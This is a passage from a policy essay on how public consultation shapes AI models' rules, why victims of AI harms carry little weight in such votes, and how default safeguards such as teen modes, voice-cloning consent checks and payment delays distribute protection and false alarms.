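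In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, and concern in a message test may not lead to pressure on a government. But if they are right, campaigners who mainly fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about harms people already recognise.

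## How public input shapes AI models' behaviour

The case for consulting the public about an AI model's behaviour is that a developer's staff should not choose the model's values alone when so many other people live with the results. But a representative sample of the public will include few victims of any particular harm, because few people suffer it in a given year. By Gallup's figures, a sample of 1,000 American adults would include only about seven recent scam victims who say AI was involved.

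Two developers have described in full how they gathered and used public input. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they then trained a model on the winning rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers. OpenAI used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave.

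### Recruitment

Huang and colleagues matched their sample to the American adult population by age, gender, income and region. Their survey company did not track race, so they could not check whether Black Americans, who reported more fraud than white Americans in AARP's survey, had a fair share of the votes. The sample also left out teenagers, who report some of the highest rates of sexual deepfakes.

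The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They expected the filter to introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% had not, and AI can harm people who know nothing about it. In the Netherlands, for example, parents lost their benefits after the tax authority used a self-learning model and wrongly accused them of fraud, whether or not they knew what such a model was.

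OpenAI's participants came from a wider range of countries, though about a third lived in the United States. They could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English. In Australia, people who mainly spoke a language other than English at home were more often victims of online fraud. Many of them no doubt read English well, but the requirement excludes people who don't, and those people may be easier to deceive. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues more broadly that deliberation favours people who can argue convincingly, so it can reinforce existing imbalances of power.

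### Questions

The 2023 participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" That wording probably made people think of their own conversations with a chatbot, although many victims of AI never used the system that harmed them.

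The organisers wrote 21 statements to start the voting, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. Participants added 1,127 more. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions, 275 were left. One deleted statement, which a fraud victim might have supported, was "The AI should report illegal activity". The organisers considered it irrelevant because training on new principles could not give the model a way to report anything.

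They also rewrote "Never sexually harass" as "The AI should never sexually harass users". The new version is clearer, but it no longer obviously covers a user harassing a woman with the AI's help. Both decisions were defensible, but they show how easily harm to third parties can be left out before anyone votes on it.

OpenAI asked people about particular answers instead of general rules. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented user requests, with four possible answers to each, then ranked the answers and explained the ranking. The researchers chose requests on which reasonable people might disagree, such as those about politics or sexual content. This method is good for learning how people want a chatbot to handle a contested question, but it is poorly suited to studying harm, which may not be visible in a single exchange. A tender message to a stranger reads the same whether a lonely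 person or a romance scammer asked for it. OpenAI acknowledges a similar weakness in that participants judged erotica, for instance, without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance.

### Voting and aggregation

In the 2023 process, participants cast 38,252 votes, an average of at most about 140 for each of the 275 remaining statements. If 4% of participants had suffered some harm, only five or six of them would have voted on a typical statement about it.

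To choose the winning statements, Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus, a score meant to stop a majority from overriding everyone else. Software first sorted participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. The score for a statement is the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

*GAC* = *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is only 0.38, however large the first group is. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement generally needed support from about 85% of each group.

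*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process was still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority that votes together on many subjects, such as a political faction. But fraud victims probably vote much like other people on everything except fraud, so the software would split them between the two groups. Suppose victims make up 4% of each group and all of them oppose a rule that 90% of everyone else supports. Then 86.4% of each group agrees, the score is 0.75, and the rule still passes.

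OpenAI looked mainly for preferences common among its participants. A second publication from the same study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released the criteria participants had used to judge answers. People rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), so the ratings show how strongly they felt as well as which side they were on. The dataset covers 986 requests, with about 17 participants for each. If 4% of participants were victims of some harm and the researchers had assigned requests at random, about half the requests would have had no victim among their raters.

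The dataset has a full version, which keeps conflicting criteria, and a core version, which keeps up to four compatible and highly rated criteria for each request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. The core version is also much easier to use, so a developer in a hurry is more likely to pick it, even though it contains fewer minority views.

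### Victims in a sample of 1,000

Suppose a developer polls 1,000 people on a safeguard that would make its chatbot refuse some requests useful to fraudsters. The sample matches the population, and 40 participants have been victims of such fraud. The safeguard needs a majority to pass, and 90% of victims and 45% of everyone else support it.

| Sample | Victims in favour | Others in favour | Total support |
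|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 victims, 960 others | 36 | 432 | 46.8% |
| 200 victims, 800 others | 180 | 360 | 54.0% |
| 200 victims, 800 others, reweighted to match the population | 180 | 360 | 46.8% |

The safeguard fails in the first sample, and would get only 47.2% even if every victim voted for it. Recruiting extra victims until they make up 20% of the sample seems to solve the problem only if their answers keep full weight. Pollsters who deliberately over-recruit a group normally reduce the weight of each member's answer so that the total still describes the population, which brings support back to 46.8%.

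Oversampling victims therefore makes the estimate of their views more precise without giving those views more influence. With 40 victims in the sample, the margin of error on their 90% support is about nine points, and with 200 it is about four. The estimate for the whole population becomes slightly less precise, because the sample contains fewer of the non-victims who make up 96% of the public.

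Precise results for each group can still matter if officials or company staff see them and have discretion over what to do. A reviewer who learns that nine in ten victims want a safeguard may adopt it even if the overall vote went against it. But the victims' influence would then depend on the reviewer's judgement, and the reviewer would be just as free to ignore them.

### Training and rule-writing

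After the vote in 2023, Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Claude's constitution, the written set of principles that Anthropic was using to train it. They reworded each statement as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In the training method, Constitutional AI, a model writes pairs of answers to a request and judges which one fits a principle better. Training then makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer.

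The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another, in the same way, on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in a standard test of stereotyping, and did about as well as the other model in mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%) and language understanding. It also explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

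This comparison is good evidence that public input can change a model's answers, but much weaker evidence about harm, because the tests measured only those answers and not what happened to anyone afterwards. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure how well the model followed its principles. They also used the same harmful requests to train both models, and suggest that requests tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. A model can't learn much from a rule about fraud, for example, if few training requests involve fraud.

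In 2024 Anthropic added at least one principle from this experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Most voters were presumably not disabled, so people do sometimes vote to protect others. A gap between who fears harm and who suffers it need not produce bad rules if voters recognise harms they don't expect to suffer themselves. They are less likely to recognise harms that few people know about.

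To turn rankings of particular answers into general rules, OpenAI built a program that ranked the same answers according to the existing Model Spec. Participants agreed with the program about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers then looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views, partly by reading their explanations and partly with an automated system. A human reader noticed that participants would want the model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated system missed this, though picking up those signs may matter more to someone in danger than any of the disputes about political speech.

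OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered dangers that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow manipulation on a massive scale. Such review can narrow a fear–harm gap, because a company has its own evidence of how people misuse its products. It can also widen the gap if the company gives commercial aims too much weight. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, which it cites as a limitation.

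The process changed the written rules more directly than it changed the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind those rules and accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them. It is hard to say how much the process changed ChatGPT's behaviour without a comparison like the one between Anthropic's two models.

### Current practice

Developers now consult far more people than in 2023, but their own staff still make the decisions. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and senior people from several departments or other internal stakeholders approve the final version. The company says many past changes came from public feedback, such as forms, published criticism and organised consultations. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the Spec around five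 values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Values this broad leave more to the model's judgement, which will make it harder to trace a particular behaviour to anything the public asked for.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models as co-authors and thank colleagues and external reviewers, but their acknowledgements mention no public vote. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that a team in San Francisco chose the values of a model used in dozens of countries. It adds that such a comprehensive document appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. OpenAI defends its own document on the grounds that detailed published rules give critics something definite to attack. Both points can be true, because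 publishing rules makes them easier to criticise without giving the public a vote on them.

The newest process is an experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could take part in discussions on people's behalf. They recruited Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and analysed answers from 746 of them. An agent interviewed each participant about a subject such as AI and privacy, then argued for their views in a discussion with agents representing simulated people. Another AI wrote the resulting policy, which divided a budget among four priorities.

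Participants rated their satisfaction with this process at 6.9 out of 10 on average. They were more satisfied when they spoke for themselves in the discussion (7.6) and less satisfied when they gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone (6.1). One participant complained that the agent was "steamrolled". The experiment did not change how any Google model behaves.

Anthis and colleagues chose budgets because an earlier version, in which agents drafted policy statements, produced too little disagreement. The simulated people were satisfied with almost any statement, and discussions ended at the first opportunity. Most participants in the 2023 vote also agreed on most statements. A gap between who fears harm and who suffers it may not show up until people have to give up one protection for another.

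In a further 5,947 discussions among AI agents representing simulated people, the final budget moved closer to a person's preferences when their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated exact numbers or spoke later. Telling an agent to argue from logic instead of personal stories and emotion made no significant difference. This suggests that a victim who says little because the subject is painful could lose influence to someone who is only worried but talks more, and that a moving story would not make up for it. But no real victims took part, and AI agents may respond to stories differently from people.

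### Datasets on who finds AI unsafe

Developers also collect ratings from many people to train and test models. If groups disagree about which answers are unsafe, averaging their ratings hides the disagreement. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the DICES dataset to reveal it. They had dozens of people rate each of 1,340 chatbot conversations, and recorded the raters' gender, age and ethnicity. In a later analysis, Homan and colleagues found that gender and ethnicity together affected how safe people thought a conversation was, especially among South Asian and East Asian women.

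PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released in 2024, recorded 1,500 people from 75 countries talking to 21 language models. Participants chose what to talk about and rated the answers, so the data show differences in both what people ask and which answers they like. Two datasets from 2025 build on this work. DIVE applies the DICES approach to AI-generated images and again finds that perceptions of harm vary between demographic groups. Community Alignment contains almost 200,000 comparisons of chatbot answers by people in five countries.

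These datasets are evidence that the choice of raters matters. But they describe people mainly by demographics, which are a weak guide to experience, so a dataset could include a representative share of elderly women and hardly any fraud victims. CoVal comes closer to explaining disagreements because it records people's reasons for their judgements. It still can't show whether someone who wants stronger warnings about scams has lost money to one or has only read about them.

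### Whether anyone asks about experience

Huang and colleagues note that the people who suffer most from AI's harms are well placed to recognise them, but they don't describe asking participants whether AI had harmed them, and neither does OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues measured participants' AI use, attitudes and personality, but not whether they had been harmed by AI. None of these processes can therefore show whether people harmed by AI voted differently from others.

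Some surveys come closer, though none is a vote on a model's rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* draws on seven rounds in which more than 6,000 people in 70 countries answered questions about how they use AI and how it affects them. In one of the project's rounds, about one in seven people said a close friend showed signs of a reality-distorting experience because of a chatbot. The share of people who had such an experience could be much lower. If everyone had five close friends and noticed every case, a rate of 3% would be enough to produce that result.

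Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on interviews that an AI conducted with 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. The interviews covered people's fears about AI and how these related to their experiences. The most common concern was unreliable answers, which 27% of people mentioned and had probably encountered themselves. One American said an employer had laid them off to replace them with AI. The interviews included only Claude users who chose to take part, so they missed anyone who had given up AI after a bad experience.

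Anthropic (2026) also surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about 20 possible harms, and the results allow a rare comparison of worry and experience in the same people. More than half (56%) worried about cognitive dependency, or people coming to rely on AI to think for them. Only about a fifth of these worried respondents said that losing access to AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. By these figures, more than half of the people who expected significant disruption were not worried about dependency.

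Disruption is an imperfect measure of harm, because a translator might miss AI badly without having lost any ability to think. Heavy users also worry less about most AI issues, so the result may partly reflect the kind of people who use it. Still, the result shows that developers can ask about fear and experience in one questionnaire. Anthropic linked the results to its proposals for government policy and announced no change to Claude.

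### Victim panels and briefings

A developer could set up a panel of victims to suggest safeguards and comment on draft rules. Anthis and colleagues mention a related idea, jury learning, in which developers choose whose judgements count based on how relevant those people are to the decision. With a panel, the developer would hear from enough victims to learn how they differ. The panel could also keep useful proposals from being lost in moderation, as the one about reporting crime was.

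Finding the members would be expensive. Recruiting 200 people who had lost money in the past year to fraud they knew involved AI would mean screening roughly 28,000 adults, at the rates Gallup reported. Advertising for volunteers would be cheaper but would favour confident people with dramatic stories. Neither method would reach victims who never learned that an algorithm rejected them. Victims who know what happened to them don't necessarily know which rule would have prevented it, and they may give too little weight to the inconvenience a safeguard causes everyone else.

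A developer could use AI agents to simulate thousands of victims at little cost instead of consulting real ones, but the simulations may reproduce views the company already holds. *DOCKET* (2026) compared language models' comments on proposed American regulations with comments people had written. The models mostly repeated points made by government bodies and industry, and rarely those made by unions, advocates or individuals. Instructing a model to play a particular kind of person did not help.

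Briefing ordinary participants before they vote is more likely to change the result without changing the rules. In the worked example, the safeguard would pass if support among people who had not been victims rose from 45% to just over 48%. In the Google DeepMind experiment, participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a discussion, although some of that change may only be inconsistency between two answers.

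Deciding what the briefing should contain is difficult. Reliable statistics exist for only some harms, and victims' stories would fill some of the gaps but could frighten people about rare events. Whoever wrote the briefing would have considerable power over the result, so the developer should not write it alone. Opponents of a safeguard should be able to add their own evidence, including how many harmless requests the safeguard would block.

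### Changing how votes count

Requiring agreement in every group lets victims block rules that might hurt them, but gives them no power to obtain rules that would help. Suppose the score used in 2023 treated victims and everyone else as its two groups. A rule supported by 90% of non-victims and only 20% of victims would score 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and fail despite 87% support overall. The safeguard in the worked example would also fail, because its score would be 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, far below the 2023 cut-off.

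Multiplying the groups' shares of support also makes the threshold harder to reach as the number of groups grows. A statement with 90% support in each of ten groups would score only 0.35. Few rules would pass, and the developer would have to settle everything else itself. An organiser could instead set a separate minimum for each group, but would still have to decide which groups deserve a veto. If victims had one and the minimum were 50%, 21 people in a sample with 40 victims could block a rule that almost everyone else wanted.

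Weighting votes by stake would give victims some influence. In the worked example, each victim's vote would have to count for slightly more than three ordinary votes for the safeguard to pass. Such weighting follows the proportional form of the all-affected principle, and somebody would again have to set the weights. Past victims are also an imperfect stand-in for future ones, because a teenager who will appear in a deepfake next year has a large stake but no history of harm.

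Developers might try to measure stakes by asking people how strongly they feel, and one of CoVal's scoring methods does something like this. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so one person's rating of 10 counts as much as an average of 5 from 16 people. Because intensity measures worry at least as well as it measures harm, such a rule could give real weight to a lone victim or to a lone person with a baseless fear. It could also give that weight to someone who had learned that a rating of 10 gets results.

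A strong argument for equal votes is that nobody has to prove they have suffered before their opinion counts in full. Participants who lose can also accept the result more easily if no one gave their opponents extra votes. Huang and colleagues appeal to this kind of fairness when they stress that everyone in their process had the same chance to speak and vote. But equal votes matter less if the company can choose the questions and reject the answers. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Such an assembly would still contain few victims of any one harm, so it would need evidence from victims as much as a company does.

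The most defensible arrangement is probably to keep votes equal but give victims more say in what happens before and after the vote. They could propose rules, help write the briefing and have their voting results published separately. In the worked example, the safeguard would still fall short at 46.8%, but the developer would have to explain publicly why it was rejecting a safeguard that 90% of victims wanted.

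## Who is protected by default safeguards

A company that agrees to provide a safeguard must decide whether to turn it on by default or leave that to users. Most people don't change default settings, so this choice largely determines who gets the safeguard.

### Optional protections and defaults

By the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of Instagram's teenage users had turned on optional parental supervision, according to Washington Post reporting quoted by ITP Live. Instagram later began automatically placing teenagers in accounts that limit who can contact them and what they see. Company figures in Yellowhammer News' *Instagram expands teen account protections with new parental notifications and AI technology* show that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 kept these protections.

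Comparing the two figures exaggerates the effect of defaults. Meta's *Introducing Instagram Teen Accounts* explains that teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings and must set up parental supervision to get it. Some of the 97% may have wanted weaker settings and given up. The figure also leaves out children who told Instagram they were adults.

People who are already worried are the most likely to use optional safeguards, but they may not be the people most at risk. Among American parents whose teenagers used TikTok, about half of those with household incomes of $75,000 or more thought their child spent too long on it, compared with 36% of poorer parents, according to the Pew Research Center. If such worries lead parents to set up controls, richer families will be more likely to have controls, whether or not their children are in more danger. Frequent AI users worry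 less than other people about AI-enabled crime, yet Voce and colleagues cite research that found frequent users of online platforms were more likely to become victims of cybercrime.

Worry doesn't always lead people to protect themselves, though. In AARP's January 2026 survey, American adults rated their worry about fraud at 7.1 out of 10 on average, but only 35% used a different password for every account. The Dutch panel study of online fear also found no sign that fearful people protected their computers better. Worried people are probably still more likely to adopt optional safeguards, but nobody has measured how much more likely they are to adopt them for AI.

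Suppose 500 worried people each have a 4% chance of suffering some harm in a year, and 500 unworried people each have an 8% chance. A safeguard halves the risk for anyone who uses it.

| | Worried | Unworried | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected harms with no safeguard | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Share who turn on an optional safeguard | 60% | 20% | |
| Harms it prevents | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Share who keep a default safeguard | 90% | 70% | |
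| Harms it prevents | 9 | 14 | 23 |

Without a safeguard, the worried group would suffer only a third of the harm, but it gets 60% of the benefit of the optional safeguard. The optional safeguard widens the gap in expected harms between the groups from 20 to 22, while the default safeguard narrows it to 15.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the safeguard works equally well for both groups and that, within each group, users and non-users face the same risk. It also assumes that nobody takes more chances because they feel protected, and that criminals don't turn to people without the safeguard. If the unworried people who switched off the default were twice as likely to suffer harm as those who kept it, the default would prevent about 20 harms instead of 23.

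The default prevents more harm mostly because it reaches more people, both worried and unworried. If 40% of each group turned on the optional version, it would prevent 12 harms, about half as many as the default. The case for defaults therefore doesn't depend on worried people being at lower risk, although it is stronger when they are.

### False alarms

A default also affects people who would have been safe without it. Take a bank filter that stops suspicious payments. One payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the filter catches 90% of the frauds but also stops 2% of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it stops 90 of the 100 frauds and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest payments, or about 22 honest payments for each fraud. The general formula is:

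*N* = *a*(1 − *q*) / (*dq*)

Here *N* is the number of honest payments stopped for each fraud stopped, *q* is the share of payments that are fraudulent, *d* is the share of frauds the filter catches, and *a* is the share of honest payments it stops.

The ratio is so high because honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones. A bank can lower it by making the filter more accurate or by checking only payments that are more likely to be fraudulent. If the bank checked only large payments to new recipients, and one in 100 of those was fraudulent, the same filter would stop about two honest payments for each fraud. But it would miss any fraud involving small sums or familiar recipients.

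The average false-alarm rate doesn't show whose payments are wrongly stopped. Honest people's payments may look suspicious if they send money to several relatives abroad, work for many different clients or have just moved house. Suppose such people make a quarter of all payments, and the filter wrongly stops 5% of theirs but only 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 2%, but their payments account for 62.5% of the false alarms. A stopped payment also harms some people more than others. A delay may hardly matter to someone buying a sofa, but a tenant who misses the deadline for a deposit could lose the flat.

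Some of these people may need the filter more than average. In Australia, for example, people who mainly speak a language other than English at home suffer more online fraud than others. A filter might prevent more losses among them but also obstruct more of their legitimate payments. A regulator would need figures for frauds caught and false alarms in each group to judge whether that trade-off is fair.

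### Age prediction and teen settings

Age prediction lets a chatbot company apply defaults to teenagers without relying on them to give their real age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT, launched in August, for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. This version restricts sexual and violent content and is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A company official quoted in Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) said teenagers don't need to change anything to get it.

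Alerts to parents are still optional. OpenAI explains that the parent and teenager must first link their accounts, and either can invite the other. If they never do, the teenager still gets the content limits, but ChatGPT cannot alert the parents in a crisis.

The prediction system uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Keegan describes in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's weekly users under 18 at about 100 million, so at that rate 12 million of them could get the adult version. OpenAI has continued to adjust the system, so the current rate may be different.

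Adults can also end up in teen mode, as users complained in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it would treat users as under 18 when it couldn't confidently confirm their age, which means misclassifying more adults to avoid missing teenagers. If the system misclassified a hypothetical 2% of 900 million adults and caught 88% of 100 million minors, teen mode would contain 18 million adults and 88 million minors. That is about one adult for every five minors, far better than the payment filter's ratio, because teenagers are much more common among ChatGPT's users than fraud is among payments.

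Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a live selfie or a government identity document, depending on the country. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that an outside company, Persona, checks these and deletes the images within seven days, and that OpenAI never receives them. This is a modest burden for someone with a passport and little concern about privacy, but a larger one for an adult who looks young and has no identity documents, or for someone who doesn't want to send a photograph to an unfamiliar company.

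The most detailed independent tests suggest that many teenagers could miss the protections. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports results from more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, and is partly funded by companies whose products it assesses. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts over a week, on subjects such as puberty, school lockers and homework. None of the accounts switched to teen mode, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

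These accounts were a hard test for a system that relies partly on how people use ChatGPT over time, so the result doesn't mean that it misses every teenager who claims to be an adult. But a child in crisis may need the safeguards in less than a week.

Teen mode had mixed results. It refused explicit sexual roleplay and more often advised teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for crisis resources, the share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% afterwards. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during the same weeks, so teen mode didn't necessarily cause these declines. The tests also measured only the chatbot's answers, not what happened to any teenager.

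Parental alerts often failed in testing. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent received an alert. The four alerts that arrived came from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. OpenAI later said that alerts could take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, but Fowler reports failures well after that. Parents who rely on alerts that rarely work may watch less closely, which could leave their children worse off than if there were no alerts.

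### Voice cloning and edited images

People cannot turn on a setting that stops strangers from cloning their voices. The person whose voice a fraudster copies is often not a customer of the cloning company, and neither is the grandmother who gets the fake call. Only the company can protect them, by checking that the speaker has agreed to have their voice cloned.

Many voice cloning companies have done little to prevent misuse. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined six companies' products in March 2025 and found that four lacked basic protections against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to tick a box saying they had permission, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*.

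More than a year later, one of them, Speechify, still had a problem, according to Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), addressed to the FTC and state attorneys general. Testers say they cloned voices on Speechify and used them to read well-known scam scripts, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. According to the complaint, the company's consent check did not establish whether the speaker had agreed. These are a consumer group's allegations, but the group based them on its own use of the product.

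Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to four voice-cloning companies in April 2026 to ask how well their safeguards worked. In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how many unauthorised clones the company detects only after users have made them, and what percentage of attempts it blocks when users try to clone "no-go" voices, which belong to certain public figures. A spokesperson told Axios that ElevenLabs blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures and uses automated and human reviews to find violations, but that description doesn't show how often the safeguards work.

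A list of forbidden voices protects famous people and anyone who might trust a fake celebrity, but it does nothing for a teenager whose voice a fraudster has copied from a video to deceive her grandparents. A consent check could protect both, but fraudsters can turn to other software. Hassan's letter cites a 2025 study by the security company NCC Group, which found that people with limited skill and money could clone voices in real time. Even a perfect check would not stop romance scams that use a ready-made artificial voice, because no real person's consent is involved. The check would also block some honest users. A woman who has lost her speech to illness, for instance, may have only old recordings of her voice and be unable to read out a new sentence.

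Limits on editing photographs of real people have similar strengths and weaknesses. In January 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs, the social network X said it had blocked Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. Journalists soon found that Grok still sometimes did so. Such limits can protect someone who never learns that anyone tried to make a fake nude of her. But they don't apply to "nudifying" apps, and strict ones could stop a woman who sells swimwear from editing pictures of herself.

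ChatGPT for Teens reminds users to be careful before uploading some images. The reminder may stop a teenager from sharing a private picture of himself, but it does little to protect a classmate whose photo he uploads.

### Payment delays and scam warnings

A bank can delay a payment without deciding whether it is fraudulent. In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, published a discussion paper on this and other ways to reduce digital payment fraud, including impersonation with deepfakes. Reported frauds had risen from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, when they totaled about ₹229 billion (roughly $2.5 billion).

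Under the proposal, banks would hold transfers above ₹10,000 (about $108) for up to an hour, during which customers could cancel them. The delay would apply to transfers to new recipients, according to Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards*, and payments to merchants would be exempt, Electronic Payments International reports. This would spare most everyday purchases. But banks would hold every other transfer above the limit, so the rule would delay far more legitimate payments for each fraud than an accurate filter would, though the inconvenience would usually be small.

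Khaleej Times' *India's central bank plans 1-hr delay for digital payments above Rs10,000* (2026) explains that the one-hour delay would give customers time to check a request or speak to someone they trust. That should help most against frauds that depend on panic, such as a caller posing as a grandson in jail, who needs the money before anyone phones the real grandson. But someone who has watched fake profits grow on a trading site for six weeks will probably still believe in them an hour later. In the United States, fake investments account for most of the losses in AI-tagged complaints, so a one-hour delay might prevent many frauds but a much smaller share of the losses.

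A warning on the screen is less disruptive than a delay but easier to ignore. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, a customer who makes 20 payments a month would see about five unnecessary warnings a year, and might learn to dismiss them. A fraudster on the phone can also tell the victim which button to press. In 2025 Japan's Osaka prefecture tried to prevent this by banning people aged 65 and over from using a mobile phone at a cash machine. The rule carries no penalty because officials regard older customers as victims and banks as allies, according to RTHK's *Osaka to ban elderly from ATM use while on phone* (2025).

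The best available results come from older transfer limits in Japan, and they are only suggestive because there was no comparison group. Losses to "refund" scams, in which a caller persuades the victim to send money while supposedly collecting a refund at a cash machine, fell sharply in the first half of 2018 after banks tightened their limits (The Japan Times, 2018). But losses to a broader category of organised fraud reached a record ¥72 billion in 2024 (The Japan Times, 2025), so fraudsters may have found other methods or other victims.

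### Universal and targeted defaults

In 2025 Japanese police were considering a limit of ¥300,000 a day, about $2,000, on cash-machine withdrawals and transfers by people aged 75 and over. About 45% of victims were in that age group, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Going This Far"... Japan's Measures Introduced as 'Voice Phishing' Targeting Elderly Increases*. That is far more than their share of the population, so there was good reason to focus on them. But the rule would have left out more than half of the victims, including those just under 75.

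An age limit would work even less well for AI-enabled fraud in the United States, where people in their sixties don't seem to lose money more often than younger adults. People aged 60 and over accounted for 14% of AI-tagged complaints and 39% of the losses, so even a perfect safeguard restricted to them would probably have missed most of both.

Teen settings have the same problem at 18. Users can still be in despair after that age, and several of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern adults. Telling someone in crisis about a hotline inconveniences other users almost not at all, so it makes sense as a default for everyone. A ban on romantic roleplay takes away something many adults want, so there is more reason to apply the ban only to children. In general, a universal default is easier to justify when it puts little burden on people who don't need it. A targeted default needs evidence that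 the group is at much higher risk or much less able to decide for itself.

Targeting can also spread a stereotype. A bank that limits only older customers' transfers implies that they are gullible, and may suggest to younger customers that they are safe. Most Americans don't see fraud that way now. In AARP's survey, 87% said it could happen to anyone, and only 9% thought it mainly happened to older people.

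Companies also need personal information to decide who belongs to a group. A bank already knows its customers' ages, but a chatbot company that wants to find teenagers must also analyse how adults use its product. India's central bank suggested that people aged 70 and over, and people with disabilities, might need a nominated "trusted person" to approve transfers above ₹50,000. A bank applying that rule would have to know which customers were disabled, and the trusted person would learn about some of the customer's spending. Older people who live alone may have nobody suitable to nominate, and relatives sometimes steal from the people they are supposed to protect.

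Rules based on behaviour avoid some of these problems. Osaka's ordinance combined behaviour with age by limiting daily transfers to ¥100,000 for people aged 70 or over who had not recently used a cash machine to send money. This spared older people who made such transfers regularly. A bank could drop the age condition and apply the limit to anyone making an unusual transfer, but this would inconvenience more people, and some groups would still trigger the limit more often than others.

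### Whether defaults are paternalistic

Some people object that a company should not protect adults from their own decisions. This objection applies to a bank that delays a customer's transfer, but hardly to consent checks in voice cloning, which protect one person from another. It is also weaker when applied to children, whom parents and schools already protect in many ways.

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler have defended defaults for adults as "libertarian paternalism", because people remain free to refuse them. A company also can't avoid choosing a default, since leaving a safeguard off until people ask for it is a choice too, and it favours people who know about the setting. But the freedom to refuse means little if the setting is hard to find, and some so-called defaults can't be refused at all. Teenagers, for example, cannot turn off ChatGPT's reduction of sensitive content.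 Keeping a default also doesn't prove that people approve of it, as they may not know it exists.

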